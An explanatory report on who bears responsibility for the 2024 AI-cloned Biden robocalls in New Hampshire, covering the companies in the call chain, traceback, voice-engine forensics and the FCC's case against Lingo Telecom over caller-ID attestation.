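# Who is responsible when AI-enabled harm passes through many companies: from cloned-voice robocalls to AI agents

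## The New Hampshire robocalls and the companies in the chain

Several parties usually contribute to harm done with artificial intelligence (AI). A developer trains the model, someone else uses it for their own purposes, and other companies carry the result to the people it affects. Regulators, courts and philosophers disagree about which of them should answer for the damage. The best-documented American example is a batch of robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded message, which imitated President Joe Biden's voice two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of 23 January 2024. A consultant ordered the calls, a magician made the recording, and three companies helped to deliver it. Responsibility is also hard to assign for AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, because their actions also pass through several companies' products.

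### From the script to the calls

Steve Kramer was a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. In September 2023, before the New Hampshire calls, he sent calls using a cloned voice of Senator Lindsey Graham to 300 likely Republican voters in South Carolina, according to the League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024). The League, a nonpartisan group that registers and informs voters, later sued him and the three companies over the New Hampshire calls.

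On Friday 19 January 2024, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a Texas company that dials lists of numbers and plays recorded messages for clients, to make about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, uses emails, texts and an interview with Kramer to time much of what happened next to the minute. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, an acquaintance who worked as a magician and freelance web designer. Carpenter turned it into speech with software from the website of ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voice generation, and had sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid him $150 through a payment app. A federal judge later dated the script to Friday, but the FCC cites the email itself, so Saturday is probably correct.

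That Saturday Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting a list of likely Democratic primary voters and a timetable. He sent the recording half an hour later. The calls were to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening, play to both people and answering machines, and finish by 8:45. On Sunday he supplied the number that would appear on recipients' screens. It was the personal mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was leading an effort to get Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot. Displaying a false number in this way is called spoofing.

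Kramer had found the number in federal campaign-finance filings. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer calls from a local area code, and that he wanted someone tied to the write-in campaign. He later gave Sullivan a different reason, telling her he had used her number because he knew she would contact law enforcement, iNFOnews reported in *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*.

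With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing message to the recording, in a different voice, telling listeners to press two or call Sullivan's number to stop further calls. It changed nothing else. In the calls, the imitation Biden used the president's favorite word, "malarkey", and told Democrats, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." At about 6:17 a stranger called Sullivan to ask about a political call he thought she had just made to him. The last robocall went out at 7:12, well ahead of Kramer's schedule. By eight o'clock, while she was out at dinner, Sullivan had received ten more calls from numbers she did not know.

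Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using equipment that belonged to its affiliate, Life Corporation. Life passed some of them to Lingo Telecom, a Michigan-based carrier that served as the originating provider, meaning the first phone company to put a call onto the public telephone network. Those calls then went to the recipients' own carriers, which delivered them to people's homes.

### What each party knew

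Kramer knew about every part of the scheme and said so. He wrote the words, chose the voters and picked the number. He told investigators that he had acted deliberately and would not apologise. Ramer (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Kramer told the press the calls were a wake-up call about the misuse of AI. Kramer also said on a podcast that the company he used to send the calls had known nothing, and that the man who made the recording had not known what it was for. But he was then presenting the scheme as entirely his own idea, so his claims about what the others knew need support from other evidence.

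Some evidence favors Carpenter. When news of the calls broke on Monday, Kramer texted him a link with the message "Shhhhhhh", and Carpenter replied with disbelief. But Carpenter had worked from the full script, so he knew the recording would use the president's voice to tell Democrats not to vote that Tuesday. Kramer's covering email also told him that "We are launching around 6pm on Sunday", though the line the FCC quotes does not mention telephones. Carpenter therefore knew the content and knew that some use was planned for the weekend, but it is less clear whether he knew that thousands of voters would hear it as a genuine call. ElevenLabs was even further removed. It offered a tool to the public, and it appears in the FCC's account of that weekend only as the maker of the software Carpenter used.

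The hardest questions concern Voice Broadcasting and depend on the added opt-out sentence. In a *Stipulation of Facts* (2024), the company agreed that it had "reviewed and edited the audio" before the calls went out, although it conceded this only for the purpose of one motion. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), Judge Steven McAuliffe reasoned that a company that notices a message lacks an opt-out notice must be familiar with that message. He was deciding whether the case could go forward, a stage at which a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so his inference is not a finding after trial.

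The edit shows that Voice Broadcasting had the message, and a number it could have rung to check, on the afternoon before the calls. Someone at the company almost certainly heard or read the message, but that person may not have known the voice was synthetic. Gail Huntley, a voter who took the call at about 6:25, thought she was hearing Biden and supposed that his words had been taken out of context. James Fieseher, who later joined the League's suit, also recognised the voice, and saw through the call after 15 or 20 seconds only because it urged him not to vote. The company also may not have known whose number it was giving out, since a firm that tells people to ring a number to get off a list would normally suppose that the number belongs to its client.

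Voice Broadcasting and Life answered that they do not do that kind of checking. In a joint court filing, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation (2024) called it "sweeping, unworkable, and unjustified" to make them review every message for which they lease dialling equipment. Life Corporation (2024) added in a separate objection that such a duty was inconsistent with its business model. Their description of the business as equipment leasing is partly supported by Kramer's history with the company. Under a lease signed in 2010, he received dialling equipment and a website for controlling the dialling himself, and over the years he used the company for hundreds of projects and millions of election calls. But Voice Broadcasting also advertised a calling service. Its website, which the FCC cites, said the company would itself ring a client's chosen prospects and play them the recording,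 which is close to what happened in January 2024.

It is harder to separate what Life knew from what its affiliate, Voice Broadcasting, knew. The two companies share owners and an address in Arlington, Texas, and the plaintiffs argued that they were one company using two names. If the same people ran both, Life may have known whatever Voice Broadcasting knew. If the companies were truly distinct, Life supplied machines and routes and may never have handled the message.

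Lingo had the least contact with the content. It "was not involved whatsoever in the production of these calls", the company told Fortune (2024), and nobody has shown otherwise. Its problem was that it gave the calls the highest level of attestation, a carrier's signed statement of what it knows about a caller and the caller's right to the number shown, based on a one-page form that Life had signed in 2021. Lingo also had general reason to be wary. By November 2023, according to the League of Women Voters, it had received some 690 notices asking about suspicious calls that had crossed its network, and many of the calls came from people posing as government offices or well-known companies. None of the notices concerned Kramer, so they are evidence of what Lingo should have expected from its traffic, but not of what it knew that Sunday.

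### How many calls

Four different totals appear in accounts of the case, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Calls | What the number counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 9,581 | Calls placed by Voice Broadcasting on Life's equipment on 21 January, showing Sullivan's number | Life's answer to an FCC subpoena |
| 3,978 | Calls from Life that Lingo put onto the public network that day | Lingo's call records, March 2024 |
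| 2,000 | The part of those 3,978 that FCC staff verified and charged to Lingo | FCC staff |
| 13,235 | Calls from Life to which Lingo gave its highest attestation | Lingo's later disclosure, May 2024, adopted by the plaintiffs |

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) against Lingo counts 9,581 calls, attributes 3,978 of them to Lingo, and proposes a penalty only for the 2,000 of those that staff had verified. On these figures, the other 5,603 calls must have reached the network through some other carrier. In Kramer's case, staff verified 3,000 calls.

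The fourth number is inconsistent with the others, since Lingo cannot have carried more of Life's calls than Life placed. The plaintiffs rely on this figure, but it came from Lingo, which supplied it about a week before the FCC adopted its notice. The agency left it out of the calculation because it had not had time to check it. Lingo may have counted repeated attempts, or calls on other days. Neither the FCC's notice nor Judge McAuliffe's ruling explains the gap. If the larger figure proved right, Lingo might have carried the whole campaign and the other carrier none of it.

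Errors in the court papers add to the confusion over the number of calls. A footnote in the 2025 ruling attributes all 9,581 calls to Lingo, and the League of Women Voters' complaint gives the total as 9,851. The League's later brief, *Plaintiffs' Response to Amicus Briefs of the Coolidge Reagan Foundation* (2024), refers to more than ten thousand falsely attested calls, although its complaint put that number at 3,978. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2024) gives a figure of about 10,000, "and perhaps significantly more". The best-supported account is that Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls and Lingo carried at least 3,978 of them.

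### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this kind of situation "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected blaming whoever stands at the top, because that lets off subordinates who shaped the result, and also rejected blaming the group as a whole, because in practice that blames nobody. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether that person was excused by compulsion or by ignorance of something they had no duty to find out.

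Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Design, testing and hospital practice all contributed to the failures. She observed that the person closest to a failure is often far from the decision that led to it. Recent work extends the idea to AI supply chains, in which a single product combines one firm's model, another's data and a third's interface. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) warn that such chains disperse responsibility, and that one AI system's output is hard to trace to its source once it becomes another's input.

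The New Hampshire authorities knew within weeks who had done what, because almost every handover left an email, a payment or a call record (the next section covers the methods). Disagreement about responsibility continued even after the facts were known, partly because "responsible" can mean three things, and whether a party in this chain counts as responsible depends on which one is meant.

Causal contribution is the widest of them. Carpenter's recording, ElevenLabs' software and Life's machines all helped to bring about the calls. So did the campaign-finance filing in which Kramer found Sullivan's number, though nobody would blame the clerk who published it. Some contributions were also easy to replace. FCC commissioner Geoffrey Starks remarked that the recording had taken only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150 (*Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, 2024). Had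 Carpenter refused, Kramer could probably have found someone else quickly. Lingo could point to the 5,603 calls that, by the FCC's figures, got through without it. Thompson rejected this excuse when officials used it, because the fact that someone else would have done the act does not change who did it. Replaceability does matter for prevention, because a refusal stops very little when it is easy to work around.

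Moral responsibility is narrower, since it also depends on what a party knew and could have done. Kramer bears most of it on any view, because he deliberately tried to keep people from voting, even if he wanted to warn the public about AI. The companies' share depends on whether ignorance excuses them when it results from how they chose to run their business. Voice Broadcasting had no legal or compliance team, according to the League's brief. Still, a firm that places millions of political calls cannot investigate every script, and few people would want a dialling company to judge which campaign messages are true. That defence is stronger for Life and Lingo than for Voice Broadcasting, which had already opened and edited the file.

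Legal liability depends on which duty the law attaches to which step, so it does not closely follow either of the other two. Carpenter made the fake voice and knew what the message would be, yet the League did not sue him. Lingo had no involvement with the message's content, but the FCC proceeded against it because a specific rule governs what an originating provider may certify. Liability can also arise when the harm does not occur. All three voters who sued had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, but Judge McAuliffe held that they were still victims of an unlawful attempt to intimidate them. Nissenbaum drew a related distinction between the law of compensation, which starts from the victim to decide who should pay, and accountability, which starts from the agent and examines what that agent did. A payment can settle the question of compensation without settling the question of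 accountability.

### Three kinds of liability

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would, where the law imposes a duty of care and the failure causes harm. The League did not plead negligence; its four claims all rested on statutes. The FCC's case against Lingo nevertheless resembled a negligence claim, because the agency faulted the carrier for skipping reasonable checks on its customer and did not allege that Lingo wanted to deceive anyone.

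Strict liability requires no fault. The claimant has to show only that the defendant did the act in question, or sold the defective product, and that the injury resulted. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the federal statute on automated calls, comes close to this. Someone who places a prerecorded call to a home without consent or an exemption owes the recipient $500, even if the caller did not know the call was unlawful. If the caller did know, a court may triple the amount.

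Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else acting on one's behalf, as when an employer answers for an employee's careless driving. Kramer never dialled a number, but in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge concluded that he was liable because Voice Broadcasting and Life had acted as his agents. The Center Square reported that Judge McAuliffe accepted the recommendation. Kramer had refused to take part in the case, so the court treated the allegations against him as true. Nobody argued over whether the two companies, which describe themselves as lessors of equipment, were his agents, a question that a contested case would have raised.

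## Tracing a call and a synthetic voice to their source

Spoofing a caller ID changes only the number on the recipient's screen. Each phone company that handles a call still keeps its own record of which company passed it along, so investigators could trace the New Hampshire calls. After the story broke, Steve Kramer told Paul Carpenter by phone that spoofing made the calls untraceable, according to a court declaration by Carpenter that the FCC quotes. The recording gave investigators a second trail, because its sound held traces of the software that made it.

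### Following one call backwards

A traceback follows a single call. Whoever reports it supplies the number displayed, the number dialled, the date and time, and an account of what happened, ideally with a recording. Reports come from phone companies, law enforcement, businesses whose names scammers have used, and call-screening services such as YouMail, whose customers flag voicemails left by robocallers. The Industry Traceback Group runs the process in the United States. It takes a case only if the source is credible, the traffic looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case merits the effort, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025).

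The Industry Traceback Group sends a notice through a secure website to the carrier that delivered the call. That carrier finds the call in its records and enters the name of the company that handed it over. That company gets the next notice, and the process repeats until the originating provider names its customer or the call can't be traced further. The Group's *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop*, a 2026 website written for Southeast Asian governments, reduces the procedure to the question "Who handed this call to you?" No company has to disclose what the caller said. If the customer named by the originating provider is a calling platform or a reseller, investigators usually need a subpoena to learn whom it was working for.

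Joshua Bercu (2025), the Group's director, told Congress that traceback began as a voluntary industry effort. The TRACED Act, a federal anti-robocall law of December 2019, gave it official standing by requiring the FCC to register a single private consortium to conduct it. The FCC chose the Group in July 2020 and has kept it since. The agency invites rival applications every year but received none in 2025, Fox (2025) reports in *Telephone and Texting Compliance*. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Letters of Intent to Become the Registered Industry Consortium* (2026) still lists the Group as the incumbent.

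The statute requires the consortium to be a neutral third party. The Group belongs to USTelecom, a trade association, and its members include companies that carry the calls it traces. Fox writes that USTelecom argues the membership is broad enough to keep the Group neutral. Wireless, cable, landline and internet-phone companies all take part, and they have some reason to watch one another. As a public check, the rules set out in the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026) also require the agency to publish a yearly list of the companies that refused to take part, with any reasons they gave.

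The older method was much slower because investigators had to subpoena the last carrier, wait for its answer, and then subpoena the next one. Since May 2021, FCC rules have required companies to answer traceback requests promptly, and on 8 January 2024, less than two weeks before the New Hampshire calls, the deadline became 24 hours. The Industry Traceback Group quotes an FCC report on one investigation in which traceback took less than a day, while subpoenas, at least four of them, would have taken two to three months. That was presumably a favorable example, but it shows roughly how much time a subpoena for every company can add.

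### How often it works

A letter to the FCC from the Industry Traceback Group (2025) gives detailed figures for two years.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected unlawful robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live calls, mostly targeted scams | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average number of hops, or companies in the path | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Companies that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
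| Completed tracebacks after which the caller received a warning or lost service | 84% | 69% |

The Group has not published an average completion time alongside these figures. If each of five companies used its full 24 hours, a trace would take about five days, but many companies presumably answer sooner. Investigators can also use a call's signed attestation to identify a company near the source before the intermediate carriers reply. In 2024 the Group identified the signing company in 70% of its tracebacks, though the signer was often not the originating provider.

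The last row of the table slightly overstates the system's success because it leaves out tracebacks that reached a dead end. A few thousand traces a year also cover only a tiny share of illegal calls, which number in the billions. The Group argues that one trace can expose a whole campaign, since a campaign usually sends the same message many times. That argument is persuasive for mass robocalls, but less so for a scammer who calls one family with a cloned voice.

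Lifetime totals are harder to use. In its letter, the Group reported 17,030 robocall tracebacks up to the end of 2024. USTelecom claimed more than 25,000 tracebacks of all kinds by May 2025, and the workshop website lists about 40,000. These totals probably cover different things, because the Group traced only 5,014 US calls in all of 2024.

The share of traces that end abroad has also fallen, from about half in 2020 to less than 10% in 2025, according to *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software. The figure depends on where companies say they are, and some of the registrations that the Group examined used stolen identities. If the drop is real, it helps investigators, who can subpoena an American company far more easily than a foreign one.

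Callers have found other ways to avoid being traced. Some enter the network through SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and make bulk calls look like ordinary mobile calls. Others break into a real company's phone system, so the trace ends at that company. In about 7% of the traces completed in 2024, the originating provider said someone had hacked its customer. The Group cannot easily tell whether such a report is true or an excuse. It also reports that more companies now say they cannot find the call in their records.

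*Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026), given to a House subcommittee, cites the Group's finding that its traces turned up 30 or more new providers in an average month of 2025. Rupy is a lawyer who helped build the Group and answered the FCC on Lingo's behalf in February 2024. He argued that tracebacks disrupt illegal calling even when no prosecution follows, because the originating provider often drops the customer. The Group's own numbers partly support this, but they do not show how many of those customers moved to another provider.

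### When a company does not answer

The FCC can cut an uncooperative carrier off from the network in three steps. It first notifies the carrier that it must investigate the suspicious traffic, block it and report back. If the reply is inadequate, the agency issues an initial order and gives the carrier a chance to respond. It then issues a final order requiring every company that takes calls directly from that carrier to refuse them. The FCC can also remove the carrier from its Robocall Mitigation Database, a register of companies that have certified their anti-robocall measures. Other carriers must stop accepting its calls within two business days of the removal.

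SK Teleco, a small carrier, went through all of this. In early 2025, people across the country received a recorded message about a $919.45 PlayStation order on their Walmart account. Those who pressed one to cancel reached live operators, some of whom posed as federal officials and asked for Social Security numbers. The FCC said the Group had traced 29 of these calls. ConsumerAffairs' *Telecom firm ordered to block Walmart-impersonation robocalls* says the callers used AI voices called "Emma" and "Carl". The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) says only that the messages were prerecorded, and gives the names as "Mary" and "Kimberly".

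SK Teleco did not dispute that it had originated 13 of the calls. Between 31 March and 11 April 2025, it received the Group's requests about the other 16 and ignored them. The FCC sent its notice on 2 December, and the company replied the next day. It blamed a spam filter for the missed requests and said it had already closed the accounts responsible and was completing its answers. It never named the customers behind those 16 calls. In April 2026 it signed for the FCC's initial order but did not reply, and on 12 June the agency cut it off.

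The Industry Traceback Group calls this the first shutdown to result from the 24-hour rule. The penalty for not responding was severe, but it came fourteen months after the last unanswered request. The final order names a company and its chief executive but doesn't identify the people who wrote the Walmart script or the operators who took the calls. If SK Teleco closed the accounts in April 2025, as it said, those customers had more than a year to find another carrier.

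### The New Hampshire investigation

Kathy Sullivan, whose number Kramer had put on the calls, emailed the New Hampshire attorney general's office at 9:11 the next morning. By then she had spoken to at least two recipients, so the authorities had specific calls to trace. The FCC, the state, the US Department of Justice and a task force of 51 attorneys general then worked on the case with the Traceback Group.

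The Group answered an FCC subpoena on 31 January 2024, ten days after the calls. It identified Lingo as the originating provider and reported that Lingo had named Life Corporation as its customer. The tracing may have finished days earlier, since 31 January is the date of the formal response.

On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. tlp.law's *FCC Releases Public Notice on Robocall-Related Permissible Blocking of Lingo Telecom* explains that the FCC also told every American carrier it could block Lingo's traffic if the company failed to control the calls within 48 hours, or failed within 14 days to stop customers from using its network for more of them. A phone company cannot stay in business if other carriers refuse its calls, and Lingo replied within a day. New Hampshire sent Life a cease-and-desist order under state election law, also on 6 February, and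 the attorneys general's task force sent Life a letter.

In a response to an FCC subpoena, dated 7 February, Life said that Voice Broadcasting had used Life's equipment to place the calls, and named Kramer as Voice Broadcasting's client. The response also included Kramer's emails ordering the calls. The traceback could not provide this information. If all of the material arrived on 7 February, the FCC had Kramer's name sixteen days before the public did.

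The public learned of Kramer's role on 23 February, when Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the recording for Kramer, who had later asked him to delete their emails. Kramer admitted responsibility on 26 February, and on 29 February he gave investigators an interview lasting more than two hours.

The FCC kept collecting documents after the confession. It subpoenaed Lingo on 13 March and received the company's call records two weeks later. Kramer and Carpenter both answered subpoenas on 20 March. Kramer's files included his emails with Carpenter, and Carpenter supplied text messages and a record of the payment. Deleting Carpenter's emails would have achieved little, because Kramer had kept copies and Life held the emails about the calls.

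The authorities could probably have proved who ordered the calls even if Carpenter had stayed quiet and Kramer had admitted nothing, since Life's emails connected Kramer to the message, the voters and the false number. Proving who made the voice would have been harder without either man's files. Kramer's intentions would also have been less clear, because the FCC relied heavily on the interview to show that he had chosen Sullivan's number on purpose.

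The traceback led to Lingo but did not reveal who had carried the thousands of calls missing from Lingo's records, because a trace shows only the route of the sampled call it follows. Identifying Kramer did not require knowing who had carried those calls, because all of the calls came from Life.

### The recording as a second trail

A speech engine is software that turns text into speech. Each engine generates sound in its own way and leaves small regularities in pitch, timing and frequency that listeners rarely notice. An analyst can train a classifier on samples from many known engines, then use it to find which one a new recording most resembles.

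Pindrop, which sells software for detecting phone fraud, analyzed the synthetic voice within days of the New Hampshire calls. It removed silence and noise from the 39-second message, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared their features with samples from more than 120 voice-synthesis engines. It concluded, with a stated likelihood above 99%, that the voice came from ElevenLabs or from a system using similar components. ElevenLabs' own public detection tool gave a likelihood of 84% for the same audio. The FCC later cited Pindrop's conclusion alongside Carpenter's account to NBC.

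Carpenter's confession makes this one of the few engine identifications that anyone has been able to check, and Pindrop was right. But one correct identification does not establish an error rate. The 99% figure measures how well the recording matched one of the engines Pindrop had sampled, and an engine outside that sample could have produced a misleading match. Pindrop's caveat about similar components matters because developers reuse one another's code and models.

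Even a perfect match would have identified only a product that anyone could use, but ElevenLabs' account records could narrow the search to one user. A commercial voice service can normally see which account generated a clip and when, and it may hold an email address and payment details. Bloomberg reported on 26 January that ElevenLabs had suspended the account behind the recording, four weeks before Carpenter spoke to NBC. The company's records could have given investigators a second way to find him, though the FCC's order cites none. There are no such records when someone makes the voice with a downloadable model on their own computer, because no outside company holds an account. Account records are also less useful when the user signs up with a false name and a stolen card.

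Deciding whether a recording is synthetic is a separate problem, and detectors vary in how well they do it. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested them on audio, video and images that had circulated online in 2024, rather than on the laboratory samples developers normally use. On the audio, open-source detectors scored 48% lower than on older benchmarks, by a standard measure of how well a detector separates fake from real. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Phone calls are harder to assess because the network compresses the sound and discards some of the detail a detector needs.

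The meaning of a detector's score also depends on how likely the recording was to be synthetic in the first place. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic, and that a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag about 50 genuine recordings along with the nine fakes, so a flagged recording is still probably real. The same detector is much more useful on a single message that investigators already have reason to doubt. The day after the New Hampshire calls, the White House said that the president had not recorded the message, so the audio analysis only had to help find its source.

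Watermarks, inaudible signals that a speech engine adds to everything it produces, could avoid some of this guesswork. A matching watermark would be better evidence than a resemblance between sounds, and a developer could in principle make it identify a particular account. But it is hard to keep a watermark in the recording. *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of distortion and deliberate attack, and none survived them all. A missing watermark therefore proves very little, because the speaker may be human, the engine may not use watermarks, or someone may have removed the signal.

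### The Rubio impersonation

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". The impostor used AI to imitate the secretary of state's voice and writing style, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails. The State Department told its diplomats in a cable on 3 July that the aim was probably to obtain information or access to accounts. The press reported the cable a few days later.

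By the end of 2025, American authorities had not publicly named a perpetrator. The FBI did not identify one either when it warned that December about a wider series of impersonations of senior officials.

The public trail ends at the Signal account. Signal sends voicemails over the internet as encrypted data, so the Traceback Group has no chain of phone companies to question. Signal does not verify display names, and it keeps very little information about its users, chiefly when an account was created and when it last connected. Opening an account requires a phone number, which could lead investigators to a carrier and perhaps to a buyer. But people can get numbers through prepaid cards, online services or someone else's phone, and officials have not said what they learned from the number used for this account.

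The voicemails might have offered another lead, since a match to a commercial speech engine would have given investigators a company to subpoena. The State Department did not release them, so outside laboratories could not analyze them as Pindrop had analyzed the Biden recording.

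## What a carrier must check before vouching for a caller

A voicemail on Signal bypasses the phone companies, but an ordinary call can carry an attestation from the provider that originated it. Lingo gave the New Hampshire calls an A, the highest level of attestation, without checking whether anyone in the chain had the right to display Kathy Sullivan's number. The FCC charged Lingo with breaking its rules, but two of the five commissioners doubted that those rules had ever specified what a carrier must check.

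### How the signature works

STIR/SHAKEN is the American system for signing calls. It is named after two sets of technical standards, Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs. FCC rules required most carriers to install it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. The system addresses an old weakness of caller ID: the caller's own equipment can supply the number, and the network may pass it on without checking it.

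When a customer places a call, the originating provider chooses an attestation level by comparing what it knows about the customer with the number the call will display. It then uses a private cryptographic key to sign a short block of data that includes both phone numbers, the time and the level. This data goes into the "Identity" header, a field in the message that sets up an internet call, and travels with the call through any carriers in between. The recipient's carrier checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows which company signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. The carrier can then weigh the level alongside other evidence, such as a sudden burst of calls from one number, and deliver the call, label it as suspicious or block it.

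A carrier also needs a digital certificate, which confirms that it is the company it claims to be and is allowed to sign calls. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, decides how carriers get and keep certificates.

The cryptography protects a carrier's statement once it is made, but whether the statement is true depends on what the carrier checked beforehand. The FCC's penalty notice *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) takes the conditions for each level from an industry standard, ATIS-1000074. A carrier that signs at level A claims that it put the call onto the network, that it has a direct relationship with the customer and can identify the customer, and that it has "established a verified association" between the customer and the number shown. A carrier that signs at level B makes the first two claims but acknowledges that it has not verified the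 number. Level C means that the carrier has no relationship with whoever started the call, as when it receives traffic from abroad.

### Where Lingo's calls failed

Lingo's calls met the first condition, since the company did not dispute that it was the originating provider. They also met the second, because Lingo could name its customer when investigators asked. That customer was Life Corporation, which had sent traffic through Lingo for 16 years. Steve Kramer and Voice Broadcasting were further up the chain, and the condition covers only the carrier's direct customer.

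The third condition was not met, because neither Life nor its client had any right to Sullivan's number. The standard gives four examples of how a carrier can verify a customer's right to use a number. The carrier may have assigned the number to the customer, or the number may belong to a range assigned to a business or wholesale customer. The carrier may have found out that the customer is authorised to use the number, such as through a business agreement, even if another carrier issued it. Or the number may have no permanent user, but the carrier can track who is using it at a given time.

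Lingo relied on the business agreement. It had assigned some numbers to Life directly, and it also sold Life SIP trunks, internet phone lines over which a business can display numbers it got from other carriers. Lingo gave those outside numbers level A too, provided the customer had certified that it would identify its own customers and had verified the numbers they used. Life had certified this on a one-page tick-box form that Lingo drafted. The form was dated 2 July 2021, two days after Lingo, then called Matrix Telecom, told the FCC that it had fully implemented STIR/SHAKEN. The form could not have covered Sullivan's number specifically, because Kramer picked that number two and a half years later.

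The accurate level was therefore B. The FCC (2024) argued when it announced the case that the false A made other carriers less likely to detect the spoofing. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how many of the calls a B would have stopped. Carriers deliver many level B calls, and recipients would still have seen Sullivan's number on their screens.

### The fine and the settlement

In May 2024 the FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million. It had never set a standard fine for a wrong attestation, so it used the $1,000 per call from its spoofing cases, reasoning that a false A-level attestation adds to the harm of a spoofed number. It multiplied that by the 2,000 calls its staff had verified. The legal maximum was $24,496 per violation. If the agency had charged all 3,978 calls in Lingo's records, the fine would have been almost $4 million by the same method.

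Lingo gave two explanations for the signatures. On 20 February 2024 it told the FCC that its switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls at level A. Five weeks later it said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The FCC said it was unclear which account was right, but concluded that Lingo had apparently broken the rule either way.

The FCC and Lingo settled on 21 August 2024 for $1 million, or $500 for each call the FCC had charged and about $250 for each call in Lingo's records. The FCC's consent decree, *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), has the same title as the penalty notice. It let Lingo pay $100,000 within 30 days and the rest in three instalments over a year. Lingo accepted the decree's account of how it had signed the calls, but only for the FCC's civil enforcement, and did not admit to breaking a rule. The next section covers the League of Women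 Voters' separate private claims against the company.

In its May penalty notice, the FCC wrote that Lingo had relied solely on Life's form. In the August decree, it wrote that Lingo had also relied on research it had once done on Life and on the pattern of Life's traffic over 16 years, but had taken no further step to find out whether Life's customers could use the number.

Under the compliance plan, Lingo may now give level A only when it supplied the displayed number to the caller. It must collect documents from every customer that buys a SIP trunk. A company has to prove its legal name, place of formation, good standing, address and working phone number. It must show that it has a real commercial presence, such as a website or shopfront, and confirm that no court or agency has ruled against it over robocalls. When Lingo carries calls for another phone company, it has to make the same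 checks and confirm with the Industry Traceback Group that the company answered the group's traceback requests on time over the past year. Lingo can't take payment for calls in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency. It must train its staff, report any breach within 15 days and file regular compliance reports. These training and reporting duties last for 36 months, until August 2027, and the FCC can add a year for each breach.

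The rule about numbers would have changed how Lingo signed the New Hampshire calls. The document checks probably would not have, because Life was an established company with a real address and a longtime customer. The checks also cover only Lingo's direct customer, and Kramer was two steps further away.

The stricter rule disadvantages some honest callers. A call centre can legitimately display a client's number that came from another carrier, but Lingo must now give such calls a lower level even when the client has agreed.

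### Was there a rule to break?

All five commissioners voted for the penalty notice, but the two Republicans only concurred, accepting the result without adopting all of the reasoning. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr*, Carr (2024) pointed out that Lingo had implemented the system and was accused only of choosing the wrong level. He worried that the agency might create new duties by "rulemaking through enforcement" and penalise companies that had relied in good faith on its earlier decisions. He also said he would keep an open mind as the case went on.

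Simington (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, went further, objecting that the FCC had left the conditions for attestation to an industry group and had never held a rulemaking, the public process in which an agency proposes a rule and takes comments before adopting it. He thought Lingo had "probably complied with industry standards", even if those standards were lax. He said other carriers could not tell how closely to investigate customers or whether to replace their existing contracts, yet they might face fines of $1,000 a call. He accepted that an agency sometimes has to act first in an urgent case, but said it should then start a rulemaking at once.

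The majority replied that the existing standard was clear enough. Level A requires a verified association with the number, and the FCC held that a carrier can't meet it with a blanket form that shifts all the checking to the customer. Lingo had no evidence connecting Life to Sullivan's number, and no practice of testing whether Life's promise was reliable. The majority also cited the Governance Authority, which lists a level A attestation on an illegally spoofed call as improper. Commissioner Starks wrote that Lingo had vouched for a relationship "that it should have known did not exist".

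Simington's best evidence is that the standard mentions a business agreement. The FCC had also said in 2020 that following the industry standards would be sufficient. A lawyer who read both texts in 2021 could reasonably have advised a carrier that a signed form was enough. But the standard's full example describes a carrier that "has ascertained that the customer is authorized to use a number". Life's form recorded its promise to check its own customers. It didn't authorise anyone to use a number, and Lingo never found out whether Life was keeping the promise. Lingo also first described the result as an accident, which weakens the argument from good faith, since a company that had deliberately relied on a contract would not normally describe it that way.

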